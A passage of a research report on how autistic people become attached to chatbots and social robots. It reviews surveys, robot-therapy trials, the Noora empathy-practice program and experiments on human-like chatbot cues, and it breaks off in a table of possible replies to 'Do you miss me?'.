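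Suriano et al. later surveyed 327 young adults and added loneliness and anthropomorphism to the analysis. Anthropomorphism and weaker theory of mind helped to explain the link between autistic traits and attachment, but loneliness and social anxiety did not, and a modest direct link remained. People with more autistic traits may therefore be more attached partly because they see the chatbot as more human, which connects the research on objects to chatbots for the first time. The findings count against the common assumption that autistic people bond with chatbots because they are lonely. Loneliness could still matter for the autistic adults in Caruana and colleagues' follow-up, who had diagnoses and whose average loneliness may differ from that of young adults in general. The new survey is not an independent check, because it comes from the same research group and again covers people aged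 18 to 35.

Autistic traits are one of several characteristics that researchers have linked to chatbot use. PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* describes a study in which most users felt no deep intimacy with their chatbots, but those prone to negative emotions felt closer to them. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* covers a survey of 504 Chinese adults that focused on people who worry about being abandoned. A developer who watched only for autistic users would miss many of the people most likely to become attached.

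### What autistic people look for in a chatbot

Small studies can show what draws people to a chatbot or puts them off, though they can't measure how often people become attached. In *Can I be More Social with a Chatbot?* (2024), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues asked six autistic and six non-autistic adults to chat with a program called Kuki, most of them for one to four weeks. Kuki has the persona of an 18-year-old woman from Leeds, and its publicity includes the promise "You need never feel lonely again!" The researchers read the chat logs and interviewed everyone afterwards.

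Most participants showed no sign of forming a relationship with Kuki, though three of the autistic ones felt comfortable opening up to it and described a connection. As a group, the autistic participants were more inclined to treat it as a person, so they expected more empathy from it and were harder to please. One told Kuki about the death of an aunt and was disappointed by the reply. Another said she had a disability and was angry when Kuki replied that things might get easier with practice. Two gave up on the conversation. The non-autistic participants mostly wanted to see what the program could do, and they were pleasantly surprised when it produced a sympathetic phrase.

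The autistic participants also scored lower on a trust questionnaire, and one who called Kuki "a safe environment" had used it for only 24 minutes in three weeks. The six autistic participants chatted for about 27 hours in total and the six non-autistic ones for about 54, though one non-autistic person accounted for 17 of those hours. If autistic people bonded with any chatbot that was available and patient, they should have reported more trust and chatted for longer than the non-autistic participants.

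However, Kuki is a poor stand-in for current assistants. It follows scripts that its developers wrote over some 20 years rather than using a language model, and it could remember little more than a user's name. An assistant that remembers the aunt and responds kindly would avoid much of what frustrated these participants. The study therefore can't rule out that autistic people would become attached to a better chatbot. It may even suggest that they would, since they wanted more from Kuki than the others did.

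Ma and colleagues looked at what self-identified autistic people say they get from ChatGPT. The researchers labelled passages in 3,984 posts and sorted the 239 labels about benefits into four groups.

| What people used ChatGPT for | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Translating between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating | 36.0% | Turning an angry draft to a colleague into a calm request |
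| Starting and organising tasks | 24.3% | Setting priorities when unable to begin anything |
| Exploring autistic identity | 20.9% | Comparing their own experiences with diagnostic criteria |
| Managing emotions | 18.8% | Asking for help when overwhelmed at a public pool |

These are shares of labels, not of people, so they don't mean that 18.8% of autistic users turn to ChatGPT for comfort. They show that much of what these users value is practical. Someone who has ChatGPT rewrite every work email may rely on it heavily without being fond of it. One user eventually couldn't send an email without its help and hated the result, which felt like "the ultimate masking" (hiding autistic traits to fit in).

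Other posts describe something closer to a bond. Some users wrote that ChatGPT was the only listener they didn't fear annoying, or that using it spared their loved ones from hearing the same worries again. Others felt that it thought the way they did. One of Xygkou and colleagues' participants reacted similarly to Kuki, finding the way it repeated things back to clarify them "quite autistic". Feeling similar to a chatbot could draw an autistic user to it even without loneliness, but neither study tested this.

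### Why these samples cannot give a rate

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in close relationships with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Eight mentioned, without being asked, that they had ADHD or autism, and many said this was a key reason the relationship was fulfilling. None had set out to find an AI partner, and several had begun by using the chatbot for job applications or creative writing.

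Eight of these 13 attached people (62%) were neurodivergent, but this doesn't show that neurodivergent people are especially likely to become attached to a chatbot. That would require comparing the share of neurodivergent people who become attached with the share among everyone else.

Autistic people could be overrepresented in a forum about AI partners even if they became attached to chatbots at the same rate as others. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 autistic users and 9,000 others, and 5% of each group becomes attached. That makes 50 attached autistic users and 450 attached others. If 30 of those 50 join the forum, perhaps because they prefer to meet people online, but only 45 of the 450 do, autistic people would make up 40% of the forum but only 10% of the chatbot's users.

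Lee and colleagues found their participants in companion communities on Reddit and Discord, and through TikTok accounts about AI relationships. They counted ADHD and autism together, so the number of autistic participants is unclear. They didn't ask about neurodivergence, so some of the other five participants may have been neurodivergent and not mentioned it.

Ma and colleagues' collection has a similar gap. They searched for posts that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism, which leaves out autistic people who use ChatGPT without writing about it and those who tried it once and stopped. The researchers also couldn't rule out that ChatGPT had written some of the posts. The two people who gave up on Kuki would not have appeared in a companion forum, but a rate of attachment has to include people like them. To calculate that rate, researchers would need to ask a random sample of chatbot users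 about diagnosis and measure their attachment with questions about comfort and loss.

### Being attached without being mistaken

Even if autistic people do become attached more readily, they may still understand what a chatbot is. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 users of the companion app Replika, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 of them. Many interviewees felt deeply attached to the chatbot but denied that it had "real" human qualities. The researchers call this "bounded personhood", meaning that the user treats the chatbot as someone who matters, but not as a human being.

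In the survey, Replika users reported far more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did (an average of 6.61 against 2.44 on the same scale). Most Replika users did not believe that any existing AI is sentient, or able to have good and bad experiences, but a large minority did (27.7%, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users). Replika users also rated their own chatbot as much more sentient than ChatGPT users rated theirs. These are group figures, so they can't show whether the users who felt the most love were also the ones who believed AI is sentient. The study did not recruit autistic people specifically, so the balance between feeling and belief may be different for them.

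One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees spoke of loving a companion while "knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back". A user's confusion can also be momentary. An autistic woman in Xygkou and colleagues' study said she had come to trust Kuki and speak freely to it. When she read messages that seemed to hint at sexual abuse, she briefly wondered whether to alert the authorities, then reminded herself that she was talking to a computer program.

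Developers therefore shouldn't treat a fond message as a sign of confusion, whether or not the user is autistic. Someone who writes "I'd miss you if you were gone" may fully understand what the assistant is. If a user asks "Do you get lonely when I log off?", the question may be sincere, and the assistant should answer it directly.

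## What do trials of robots with autistic children show, and does it carry over to chatbots?

Social robots can hold many autistic children's attention, and in sessions led by an adult they seem to teach some social skills about as well as a human therapist does. The trials are small and their results conflict, so it is unclear whether robots do any better. The trials are also weak evidence about chatbots. The children practised set exercises, usually for a few hours in total and with a therapist or parent beside them, whereas a chatbot user can talk about anything, alone, for years. The nearest trial of a language-based tool tested Noora, a practice program that helped autistic teenagers and adults reply more sympathetically. Noora was also tightly scripted, and its designers did not intend it to be a friend.

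### What happens in a session

Many of the trials use a small humanoid robot such as NAO, which is about the size of a two-year-old, to teach basic social skills. One of these is joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as someone else, for instance by following their gaze. A typical exercise has four steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a skill or gives a cue, such as turning its head towards a picture.
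2. The child responds by looking at the picture, copying a gesture or answering a question.
3. The robot rewards a correct response with praise, a sound or a movement. After a mistake, it repeats the cue or gives a clearer one.
4. The therapist watches throughout, helps if the child gets stuck and decides when to try something harder.

In *Sally and… Cozmo?*, Ghiglino, Floris and colleagues (2025) used a toy robot called Cozmo to help children practise theory of mind. Cozmo put an object in one place and "fell asleep", and the child moved the object. Cozmo "woke up" and asked the child to predict where it would look. The right answer was the original place, because Cozmo was "asleep" during the move. If the child struggled, the therapist gave a spoken hint, then a gesture, then physical guidance. Later sessions added more hiding places and longer delays.

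The therapist triggered all of Cozmo's actions from a tablet. Researchers call this "Wizard of Oz" control. When a robot controlled this way seems patient and well timed, the reason may be the person operating it.

Researchers had good reasons to expect robots to help. A robot can repeat a gesture identically twenty times, without the shifting facial expressions and tones of voice that make people hard to read. This consistency should suit autistic children if they are less certain what other people will say, as Vicente and colleagues propose. A robot is also novel and fun, so a child may practise for longer.

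The same predictability could be a drawback, because children have to learn to deal with people, who are unpredictable. A child who gets used to a partner that always waits and never changes the subject may find it no easier to cope with other children on a playground. The trials therefore have to test both whether children learn from the robot and whether they then use those skills with people.

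### Are robots as good as human therapists?

The largest recent evidence comes from two randomised trials that David, Baxter and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder*. In both, the therapy taught joint attention, imitation and turn-taking. In the first trial, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 attended 12 sessions in a clinic. Children who worked with the robot did as well as those who had conventional treatment and were significantly more engaged. The second trial tested a simpler set-up, suitable for schools and homes, with 63 children whose average age was 5.9. After five sessions, outcomes were again equivalent to those of standard treatment.

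Showing that two groups are equivalent takes more than finding no significant difference between them, which can easily happen by chance in a small trial. Researchers first decide how big a gap would matter, such as two points on a 20-point test. They then have to show that the true gap between the groups is very probably smaller than that in either direction. The result means more if they chose a small gap.

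Even a strict equivalence result doesn't prove that either treatment worked. Four-year-olds develop quickly, and most would learn something during a trial anyway. If both groups gained three points and untreated children would also have gained three, neither treatment added anything. David and colleagues compared the robot with standard treatment, not with no treatment, so their trials can't rule this out. The problem is worse in the second trial, because five sessions left little time for a difference between the groups to develop.

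The practical argument for the robots in these trials is that they might save therapists' time. HealthDay (2026) quotes the researchers on "reducing the human workload that traditional therapies impose". How much time they would save depends on how much of the session a robot can run without a therapist.

Chung, Sin and Chow (2025) did include an untreated group in their trial, which Hedrih (2025) describes in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*. They assigned 60 children, aged 5 to 11, to three groups. One group had 12 weekly sessions with a therapist and the robot NAO, another had the same sessions with a therapist alone, and the third had no treatment. On a standard autism assessment, the robot group improved more than both of the others. In parents' ratings, both treated groups did better than the untreated group, but the robot group did not do significantly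 better than the therapist-only group.

Other trials have found weaker effects. Physician's Weekly summarises a study of 73 children aged 3 to 8 that compared usual care with pivotal response treatment, a therapy that builds on the child's own interests, delivered with or without a robot. Directly after treatment, parents and teachers saw no significant difference in social communication between the three groups. Differences emerged by the three-month follow-up, so a trial that ends with treatment may miss a slower effect.

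Autistic children can also engage more with a robot without learning more from it. The review *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* describes an experiment in which 30 autistic children looked at a robot for longer than at a human partner but did no better on the task. In a longer study of five children, the children again did about as well with the robot as with the human partner, but the robot had to give more prompts.

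Two smaller studies reported large advantages for robots, but their designs make the results hard to interpret. *Enhancing Communication in Minimally Verbal Autistic Children* (Di Cara, La Fauci and colleagues, 2025) reports on 37 children aged 4 to 12 who had very little functional speech. For 45 minutes a week over 12 weeks, 19 children had speech therapy with a therapist and the robot NAO, and 18 had standard speech therapy. Averaged across the language measures, 159% more children improved in the robot group than in the standard therapy group.

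However, the main statistical test treated each language measure, not each child, as a data point. Some of those measures are totals of others, so the p-value (below .001) makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Di Cara and colleagues also found that requests by children with the robot rose from 6.8 in the first session to 16.7 in the last. They didn't count requests in the other group, so the trial can't show whether ordinary speech therapy would have produced the same rise. They registered the trial only after enrolment had begun, which makes it harder to check that they kept to their original plan.

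The Cozmo study used a crossover design, in which every child gets both treatments and half get them in the opposite order. This lets researchers compare each child with himself or herself, which helps because autistic children differ so much from one another. The 14 participants, who averaged about 12 years old, gained 3.86 points on a theory of mind test during training with Cozmo and lost 0.29 during standard therapy alone. On emotion recognition, they gained 2.64 with Cozmo and 0.21 with standard therapy alone. But the Cozmo training added false-belief exercises to standard therapy, and those exercises might have worked just as well with a doll. All the children could speak and needed relatively little support.

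A real animal may help children more than a robotic one. In *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted*, Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen (2025) studied 65 children aged 7 to 16, 31 with autism and 34 with Down syndrome. Children had five weekly sessions with either a real dog or a robot dog that could follow them and respond to commands, or had no sessions. Parents reported more improvement in emotional attunement and emotion regulation in the real-dog group than in either of the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly on four other skills, including social confidence and social motivation.

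That comparison isn't fully randomized, because the researchers recruited the robot group separately and later. One researcher also ran all the robot sessions at the university, while several licensed therapists ran the dog sessions near the children's homes. The result is still a reason not to assume that autistic children will do best with a machine.

### What the pooled results allow one to say

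*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) is a meta-analysis of trials of social robots of all kinds. Five of the trials Kim and Jeon found, with 151 autistic children in total, could be combined to estimate the effect on social and communication skills.

| Robot | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CommU | Joint attention | Robot group did better (effect size 1.07) |
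| NAO | Use of gestures | Robot group did better (1.07) |
| NAO | Social responsiveness and starting interactions | Robot group somewhat better (0.52), borderline overall |
| NAO | Severity of autistic behaviour | Both groups improved, with no significant difference |
| iRobiQ | Eye contact | Similar improvement with a robot or a therapist |

The pooled effect size was 0.45 in favour of robots. This type of effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely children's scores spread around the average. Dividing by the standard deviation means that results from tests with different scales can be compared. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect size of 0.45 would mean that the robot group scored 4.5 points higher on average.

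The 95% confidence interval, the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.52 to 1.42. On the same test, that means an average result between about 5 points worse and 14 points better with a robot. Because the range includes both zero and a large benefit, the trials don't establish whether robots help on average.

A therapist who is thinking of buying a robot needs to know something else: what effect to expect in her own clinic, which may differ from the average. The prediction interval answers that question, and it was far wider, from −1.66 to 2.56. It adds together two sources of doubt, namely uncertainty about the average and real variation between settings:

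prediction interval = average ± t × √(variance between trials + squared standard error of the average)

In a new clinic, a robot could plausibly turn out much better or much worse than the alternative. The average effect across the five trials was 0.45, but the 95% prediction interval for a new trial runs from about −1.7 to 2.6. That interval is 0.45 ± 2.78 × √(0.453 + 0.122), where 2.78 is the t multiplier for five trials, 0.453 is the variance between trials, and 0.122 is the square of the standard error (about 0.35, based on the confidence interval).

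More trials would narrow this range, but if settings vary as much as these five trials suggest, even an unlimited number would leave a prediction interval of roughly −0.9 to 1.8. To narrow it further, researchers would have to find out why robots work in some settings and not in others.

Part of the reason may be that the trials tested very different things. *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* describes the CommU trial, which produced one of the two largest effects. Children spent five minutes with a person, five with the robot and five with a person again. The trial tested whether a brief demonstration helps straight away, which has little in common with testing three months of therapy, so an average across the two kinds of trial is hard to apply to either.

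Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, the bottom grade of four, because the participants knew whether they had a robot, the interval was very wide, and the evidence covered only autistic children with humanoid robots. Their review covers studies from 2015 to 2024, so it doesn't include David and colleagues' two trials. Those trials had 132 children, nearly as many as the whole pool, and found no advantage over standard treatment in what the children learned. Adding them would probably pull the average closer to zero. Kim and Jeon conclude that robots are best used to support human care, not to replace it.

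### Do the skills reach other people?

The best sign that children can carry a skill over from a robot to people comes from a study in their homes. In *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) gave 12 families a robot for 30 days. The children were 6 to 12 years old. Each daily session lasted about half an hour and included a story and three games, which got easier or harder depending on how the child did. The robot ran without help from researchers, but a parent or grandparent took part every day. The robot looked at the child, then the screen, then the caregiver, to encourage the child to share the moment with a person.

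An independent assessor tested joint attention away from the robot at four points, and nine children had usable results:

| When | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.89 |
| First day with the robot | 15.67 |
| Last day with the robot | 20.89 |
| 30 days after it left | 18.22 |

The scores did not improve in the month before the robot came, so ordinary development probably does not explain the gain of about five points that followed. A month after the robot left, about half of that gain had gone, and what remained was no longer statistically significant (p = .083). The benefit may have faded, or the study, with nine children, may have been too small to detect what was left. The study had no comparison group, so daily games with an attentive parent might have achieved the same without a robot.

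*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a much less welcome pattern. Its participants were 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already had Qrobot, a commercial penguin-shaped desktop robot that talks, tells stories and sets quizzes. Half the families, chosen at random, put the robot away for eight weeks, while the others kept using it as usual.

| Measure | Kept the robot: start → end | Robot removed: start → end |
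|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, rated by guardian (lower is better) | 37.80 → 32.58 | 40.35 → 40.17 |
| Social motivation, rated by guardian | 35.10 → 30.21 | 32.80 → 41.17 |
| Empathy, rated by guardian | 37.40 → 34.89 | 34.80 → 40.61 |
| Reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 13.80 → 13.26 | 13.75 → 16.61 |

Children who kept the robot became less anxious, which is a benefit in itself. But they also became less interested in other people, while children who lost the robot became more interested. One guardian described a child who answered the robot's questions about emotions correctly but seemed confused or indifferent when his sister cried. Another said that in the third week without the robot, her son began bringing her picture books and asking her to read.

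This doesn't prove that the robot held the children back. The guardians who rated social motivation and empathy knew whether the robot had been put away, and some may have expected a change. The children took the eyes test themselves, so expectations are less likely to have affected those scores, though the test itself is disputed. Eleven guardians also reported more shared activities, such as reading and outdoor play, once the robot was away, and nine reported more time with tablets or television. If the extra reading and play caused the improvement, a family could have had the same benefit without giving up the robot.

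The two home studies may have had different results because Scassellati and colleagues' robot repeatedly directed the child's attention to a parent who was part of the game, whereas Qrobot was simply there to play with. That suggests a machine is more likely to help with human relationships if its designers include other people in the activity. No trial has tested this idea by giving two groups the same robot and varying only whether other people take part.

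### Attachment, endings and fading interest

The trials of therapy robots gathered very little evidence about how autistic people bond with machines. None of the studies described here used a scale of attachment to the robot. Meng and colleagues came closest, because they asked guardians about the relationship. One mother called her son's bond with Qrobot "very close", but we can't tell from her description whether he turned to it for comfort when upset, which is one of the four markers of attachment.

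In *Psychological perspectives on robotic assisted pivotal response treatment in autism*, Benedicto-Rodríguez, Bellon-Berna and Ferrández (2025) measured children's moods. Before and after each session, 17 children chose a face that showed how they felt. Nine worked with the robot Pepper and eight with an instructor. Mood scores changed significantly only in the robot group, but most scores in both groups were already at the top of the scale before the session. The researchers assigned children to groups partly by their preferences, not at random. A child who enjoys a session also isn't necessarily attached to the robot.

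There is slightly more evidence about how children react to losing the robot. Meng and colleagues warned guardians that children might be disappointed, advised them how to respond and asked them to watch for lasting distress, such as disturbed sleep. Guardians often said that children needed to adjust at first and were then stable; one said that the child asked where the robot was a few times and adapted after about a week. This is reassuring, but it comes from interviews, not from a measure of distress. None of the children had owned the robot for more than three months when the study began, and two of the 20 who lost it were missing from the final results.

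In Van Der Steen and colleagues' trial, children learned to say goodbye to the dog or robot dog in the first session, and the last session ended with a farewell. This is sensible practice, and gentler than the sudden closure faced by families who owned Moxie, a commercial companion robot. But the parents' questionnaire covered social and emotional skills, not whether a child missed the robot. Di Cara and colleagues looked for fear and discomfort during sessions and saw none, but their observations didn't cover the weeks after the robot, NAO, had gone.

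Scassellati and colleagues note that the effects in early studies tended to weaken as children got used to the robot, which suggests that novelty played a part. In their own month-long study, sessions averaged 27 minutes at the start and 25 at the end, and caregivers' daily ratings of engagement showed no steady change. The children probably didn't get bored within the month, though some may have kept playing because their families had agreed to daily sessions. The study doesn't show whether their interest would last a year.

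### Noora, a chatbot for practising sympathetic replies

Noora is more relevant to this report than any robot, because its users respond in words and many are adults. Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested it in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*. Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* explains that Noora runs on a large language model, but people wrote and checked its scenarios in advance.

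In each exercise, Noora presents a statement that someone might make, such as a complaint about a stressful job. The user decides whether it is positive, negative or neutral, then types or speaks a reply. Noora shows confetti on the screen if the reply is suitably empathetic, and suggests a better one if it is unsupportive or off-topic. The program then moves on, because it cannot hold a long, open-ended conversation.

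The trial described in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) had 30 autistic participants aged 11 to 35, who could hold a 20-minute conversation but had some difficulty replying with empathy. Half used Noora straight away and half went on a waiting list. The first group was asked to do ten exercises a day, five days a week, for about four weeks, or around 200 replies in total.

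Before and after this period, each participant had a 20-minute video-recorded conversation with a person, and independent raters scored the replies. In the Noora group, the share of suitably empathetic replies rose from 16.67% to 50.94%, while the waiting-list group hardly changed. These conversations are a better test than a score inside the app because participants had to use the skill with a person.

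A second study followed three autistic interns, aged 19 to 22, at a hospital. They used Noora before or after their shifts, and job coaches tested them by making remarks in ordinary conversation, such as saying they felt overwhelmed. One intern had responded with empathy about half the time before starting Noora and scored between 75% and 100% afterward. Another started from about 29% and also reached high scores. The third, whose replies had been mostly brief and literal, improved once he could dictate his answers instead of typing them. The interns started at different times, so improvements that followed each start are unlikely to be a coincidence, but three people are too few to show how often Noora would work.

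The main weakness of the randomised trial is that it compared Noora only with a waiting list, so it shows that practising with Noora beat doing nothing, but not that it beat a worksheet or a human coach. The second recording came right after the four weeks, so it can't show how long the gain lasts. The raters also scored how a reply sounded, not how much the speaker cared. Many autistic people care a great deal and express it in ways that others miss, as the double empathy problem predicts. A user may still want to reply more conventionally at work, and Dolan notes that Noora is meant for people who have asked for this kind of help.

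Koegel told Dolan that Noora "was not designed to be a 'friend' replacement". In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, she stresses the value of having an expert make sure that an AI tool is building communication skills. Stanford's wider research programme plans to enrol 540 people aged 11 to 35, according to the registry entry *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism*. A study of that size could show who benefits most and, if the researchers ask about it, whether anyone grows attached to the AI program.

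### From robots and Noora to open-ended chat

These trials compared a robot with a therapist, a dog, a waiting list or an empty shelf. None compared robots with different characters, such as a warm one and a matter-of-fact one. So even if every result applied to chatbots, developers could not use the results to decide whether an assistant should express affection, use figures of speech or claim to have feelings. The evidence about whether talking to a machine helps or harms might carry over, depending on how similar using a chatbot is to the situation in the trial.

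Age is the most obvious difference. Most of the children were under 13, and an adult decided when they saw the robot and when they stopped. Autistic adults make those decisions themselves and have little use for practising how to follow someone's gaze. Robot studies with autistic adults are rare. *Social robots in adult psychiatry* describes one with 15 job seekers aged 18 to 25, seven of whom practised interviews with a remotely controlled android on three days. That study is too small and too short to make up for the lack of research on adults. Noora provides better evidence on adults, since its age range extends to 35.

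Supervision matters more than age for safety. In the clinic trials, a therapist could see that a child was upset or had misunderstood, and could stop the session. In Scassellati and colleagues' study, a caregiver had that role. Someone using a chatbot alone at night has nobody to do this. Kim and Jeon found that people generally accepted robots more readily when staff gave dedicated support, and only two of the 34 studies in their review took place in the community or at home. The absence of reported harm in supervised sessions is therefore poor evidence that unsupervised use is safe.

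Scripts removed another source of risk, because researchers knew in advance nearly everything that NAO or Noora could say and could take out a misleading phrase before anyone heard it. A general assistant composes each reply as it goes and may word the same answer differently each time, so it lacks some of the predictability that made robots seem promising for autistic children. It can also make a promise, exaggerate its praise or invent a fact, none of which a trial of a fixed script would reveal.

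The robot trials involved much less contact than everyday chatbot use. Twelve sessions of 45 minutes come to nine hours, and the children in the 30-day home study each spent about ten and a half hours with their robot. The ChatGPT and Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues surveyed spent more than three hours a week with their chatbots, so they would pass both totals within a month. Attachment and dependence may take more hours of contact to develop than these trials provided. Trials of general-purpose chatbots that measure reliance directly are a better guide to this risk than any robot study.

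Therapy robots and Noora also have a different purpose from chatbots. They succeed if the user gets better at dealing with people and eventually doesn't need them. A general assistant has no such end point, and a companion app earns money when its users stay. A company therefore can't use these trials to argue that chatting to a companion will improve an autistic person's social life. It would need to measure the person's dealings with other people, as Koegel and colleagues did, because Meng and colleagues' results show that a child can love a machine and find it easy to use while becoming less interested in being with other people.

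The effect of having a body is the hardest to predict. A robot can point, share a child's gaze and sit in the same room, so it is suited to teaching skills that a text chatbot cannot. Its physical presence might also make it easier to bond with. But a chatbot can discuss a person's job or divorce, which Cozmo could not, so attachment to a chatbot could be weaker or stronger than attachment to a robot. The trials did not measure attachment to either.

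Noora provides the strongest case for applying some of this research to general assistants. If an autistic user asks a general assistant for help practising a conversation, it can reasonably offer short exercises with specific feedback, and the user should try the skill with a person soon afterwards. The assistant's feedback may be less reliable than Noora's because nobody has checked its examples in advance, so it should present its suggestions as one way to reply. It should offer this practice only to people who want it.

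## How human should the assistant seem, and what should it say about its own feelings?

An assistant can be friendly and call itself "I", but it shouldn't claim that it missed the user, lived a life or had feelings between conversations. In a four-week trial, chatbots that simulated emotion and sought closeness left people sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, with no measurable benefit to their wellbeing. The participants came from the general population, so for autistic users the argument also rests on how a literal reader would take such claims. Most people already know that a chatbot isn't human, so notices reminding them are a poor substitute for honest answers.

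### What human-like cues do to trust and attachment

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activity of a language model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". This covered human-like behaviours: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, talking about itself and showing interest in the user. They made five versions, from cold and formal to intensely warm. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

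The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference with warm versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

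The warm versions were more engaging at first, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session. Some people came to want the AI more while liking it less, and about one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

Participants grew most attached to a moderately warm version of the AI and less attached to the warmest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models and found that the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level of warmth at which attachment peaked, so developers can't assume that moderate warmth is the safe choice. The coldest version also caused problems. Participants could choose to say goodbye to their AI at the end of the study, and 15.8% of those who did so with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

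The trial can't show which cue mattered most, because it varied the humour, the emotion and the life story together. It tested memory separately, by giving some participants a chatbot that could use their earlier conversations. They noticed the memory, but it had little effect on attachment. Even without memory, people thought the warm versions were more personalised, so a chatbot that acts like a friend may seem to remember things it doesn't.

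*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on narrower sets of cues. The table combines those results with Kirk and colleagues' findings.

| Cue | Example | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronoun | "I found three flights" instead of "The system found three flights" | No overall increase in how human the system seemed |
| Human name, informal tone and conversational phrases | "Hey, it's Emma!" | Seemed more human, but the experiment changed all of these together |
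| Emotional sympathy | "I feel so sad for you" | Seemed more human when the chatbot was openly a chatbot, but not when it had a human name |
| Memory | "You told me about your interview" | Little effect on attachment; slightly more friend-like |
| Life story and simulated emotion | "I grew up by the sea" | Part of the mixture that raised attachment, not tested alone |

The result for sympathy shows that an assistant can call itself a chatbot and still seem more human when it claims to feel sad, so developers can't rely on labels alone.

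Typing delays are harder to assess. *Beyond Words* (2025) studies chatbots that pause and correct themselves as they type, because this can suggest a thought process and make a program seem alive. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) varies waiting dots along with the chatbot's name, picture and tone, so it can't isolate the effect of the dots. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) has a better design, separately varying identity ("AI-Bot-002" with a robot picture or "Jamie" with a human silhouette), emotional expression and emojis. But it studies people's willingness to help a chatbot, not their attachment to it.

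Freire and colleagues describe a study in which people who saw ChatGPT as more intelligent were more likely to take its advice, while those who saw it as having more feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. Removing emotional language may therefore reduce attachment without making anyone more careful about wrong answers.

When an assistant says things like "I was lonely without you," users who believe it may also come to feel responsible for it. In a study of 582 posts about mental health from a Replika forum, which Freire and colleagues also discuss, some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's apparent emotions and needs, occasionally ahead of their own. These users chose to post, so the study can't show how common this is.

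### Do autistic people prefer machines that seem less human?

*I Hadn't Thought About That* (Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues, 2025) cites three works for the claim that autistic people prefer less human-like robots and chatbots. These are a narrow base for a general claim about adults and text assistants. Two are about robots, an overview of robot-assisted autism therapy (Ricks and Colton, 2010) and a critical review of robot research (Rizvi and others, 2024). The third, *Chatbot anthropomorphism might not be the design for all* (Ko, Lin and Yeh, 2024), examines how autistic people respond to human-like chatbots.

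Some of the robot experiments are very small. In 2006, Robins, Dautenhahn and Dubowski compared how four autistic children responded to plain and human-like versions of a doll and of an actor playing a robot. At first, the children responded more readily to the plain versions. A plain appearance has no obvious equivalent in text, but the closest might be a reply without small talk or claims of emotion.

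The role a robot is given, as well as its appearance, may explain a dislike of human-like robots. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* found that researchers tended to cast the more human-like robots as mentors who diagnosed autistic people or taught them to behave more conventionally. A child might object to being corrected, whatever the robot looks like. Only 13.9% of the robot studies in that review used robots that were not human-like, so there have been few chances to separate the two explanations.

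This preference is compatible with the surveys in which autistic adults were more likely than others to feel that objects have feelings, because liking a human-like design is different from attributing feelings to something. A person might find a chatbot's small talk tiring and still worry that closing the window will hurt it. The paperwork and crisps that people felt sorry for don't look or sound human. The findings also come from different groups, since much of the robot research involved children and the object surveys involved adults.

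If both findings hold for chatbots, a plainer assistant might be more comfortable for autistic users without preventing attachment. It could even encourage attachment by removing features that put them off. To find out, researchers would need to vary one cue at a time and measure comfort and attachment separately.

In the meantime, developers shouldn't give autistic users a deliberately robotic character. Rizvi and colleagues note that people have long dehumanised autistic people by comparing them to robots. They interviewed 16 people who build human-like AI, and nearly all overlooked what their systems might teach users about "normal" communication. Developers who treat small talk as human and directness as mechanical make the same dehumanising comparison. An assistant can be direct, courteous and interested in the user's problem without claiming to have had a childhood.

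### Four answers to "Do you miss me?"

An honest answer from a typical text assistant starts with how the program works. When the model receives text, it produces a reply using the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any saved notes about the user. Nothing then happens in that conversation until the user writes again. The same model may be answering thousands of other people, but it isn't waiting for this one. Some products run scheduled tasks or update their notes between chats, and their answers should reflect that.

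The replies below are invented examples.

| Reply | Is it true? | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I missed you so much!" | No, because nothing was waiting for the user | The user's absence caused suffering |
| "No. I have no feelings." | The "no" is right, but the rest is more certain than the evidence allows | The assistant dislikes the user |
| "I don't know whether I have feelings." | Reasonable, but it leaves out what is known about the time between chats | "Probably yes" |
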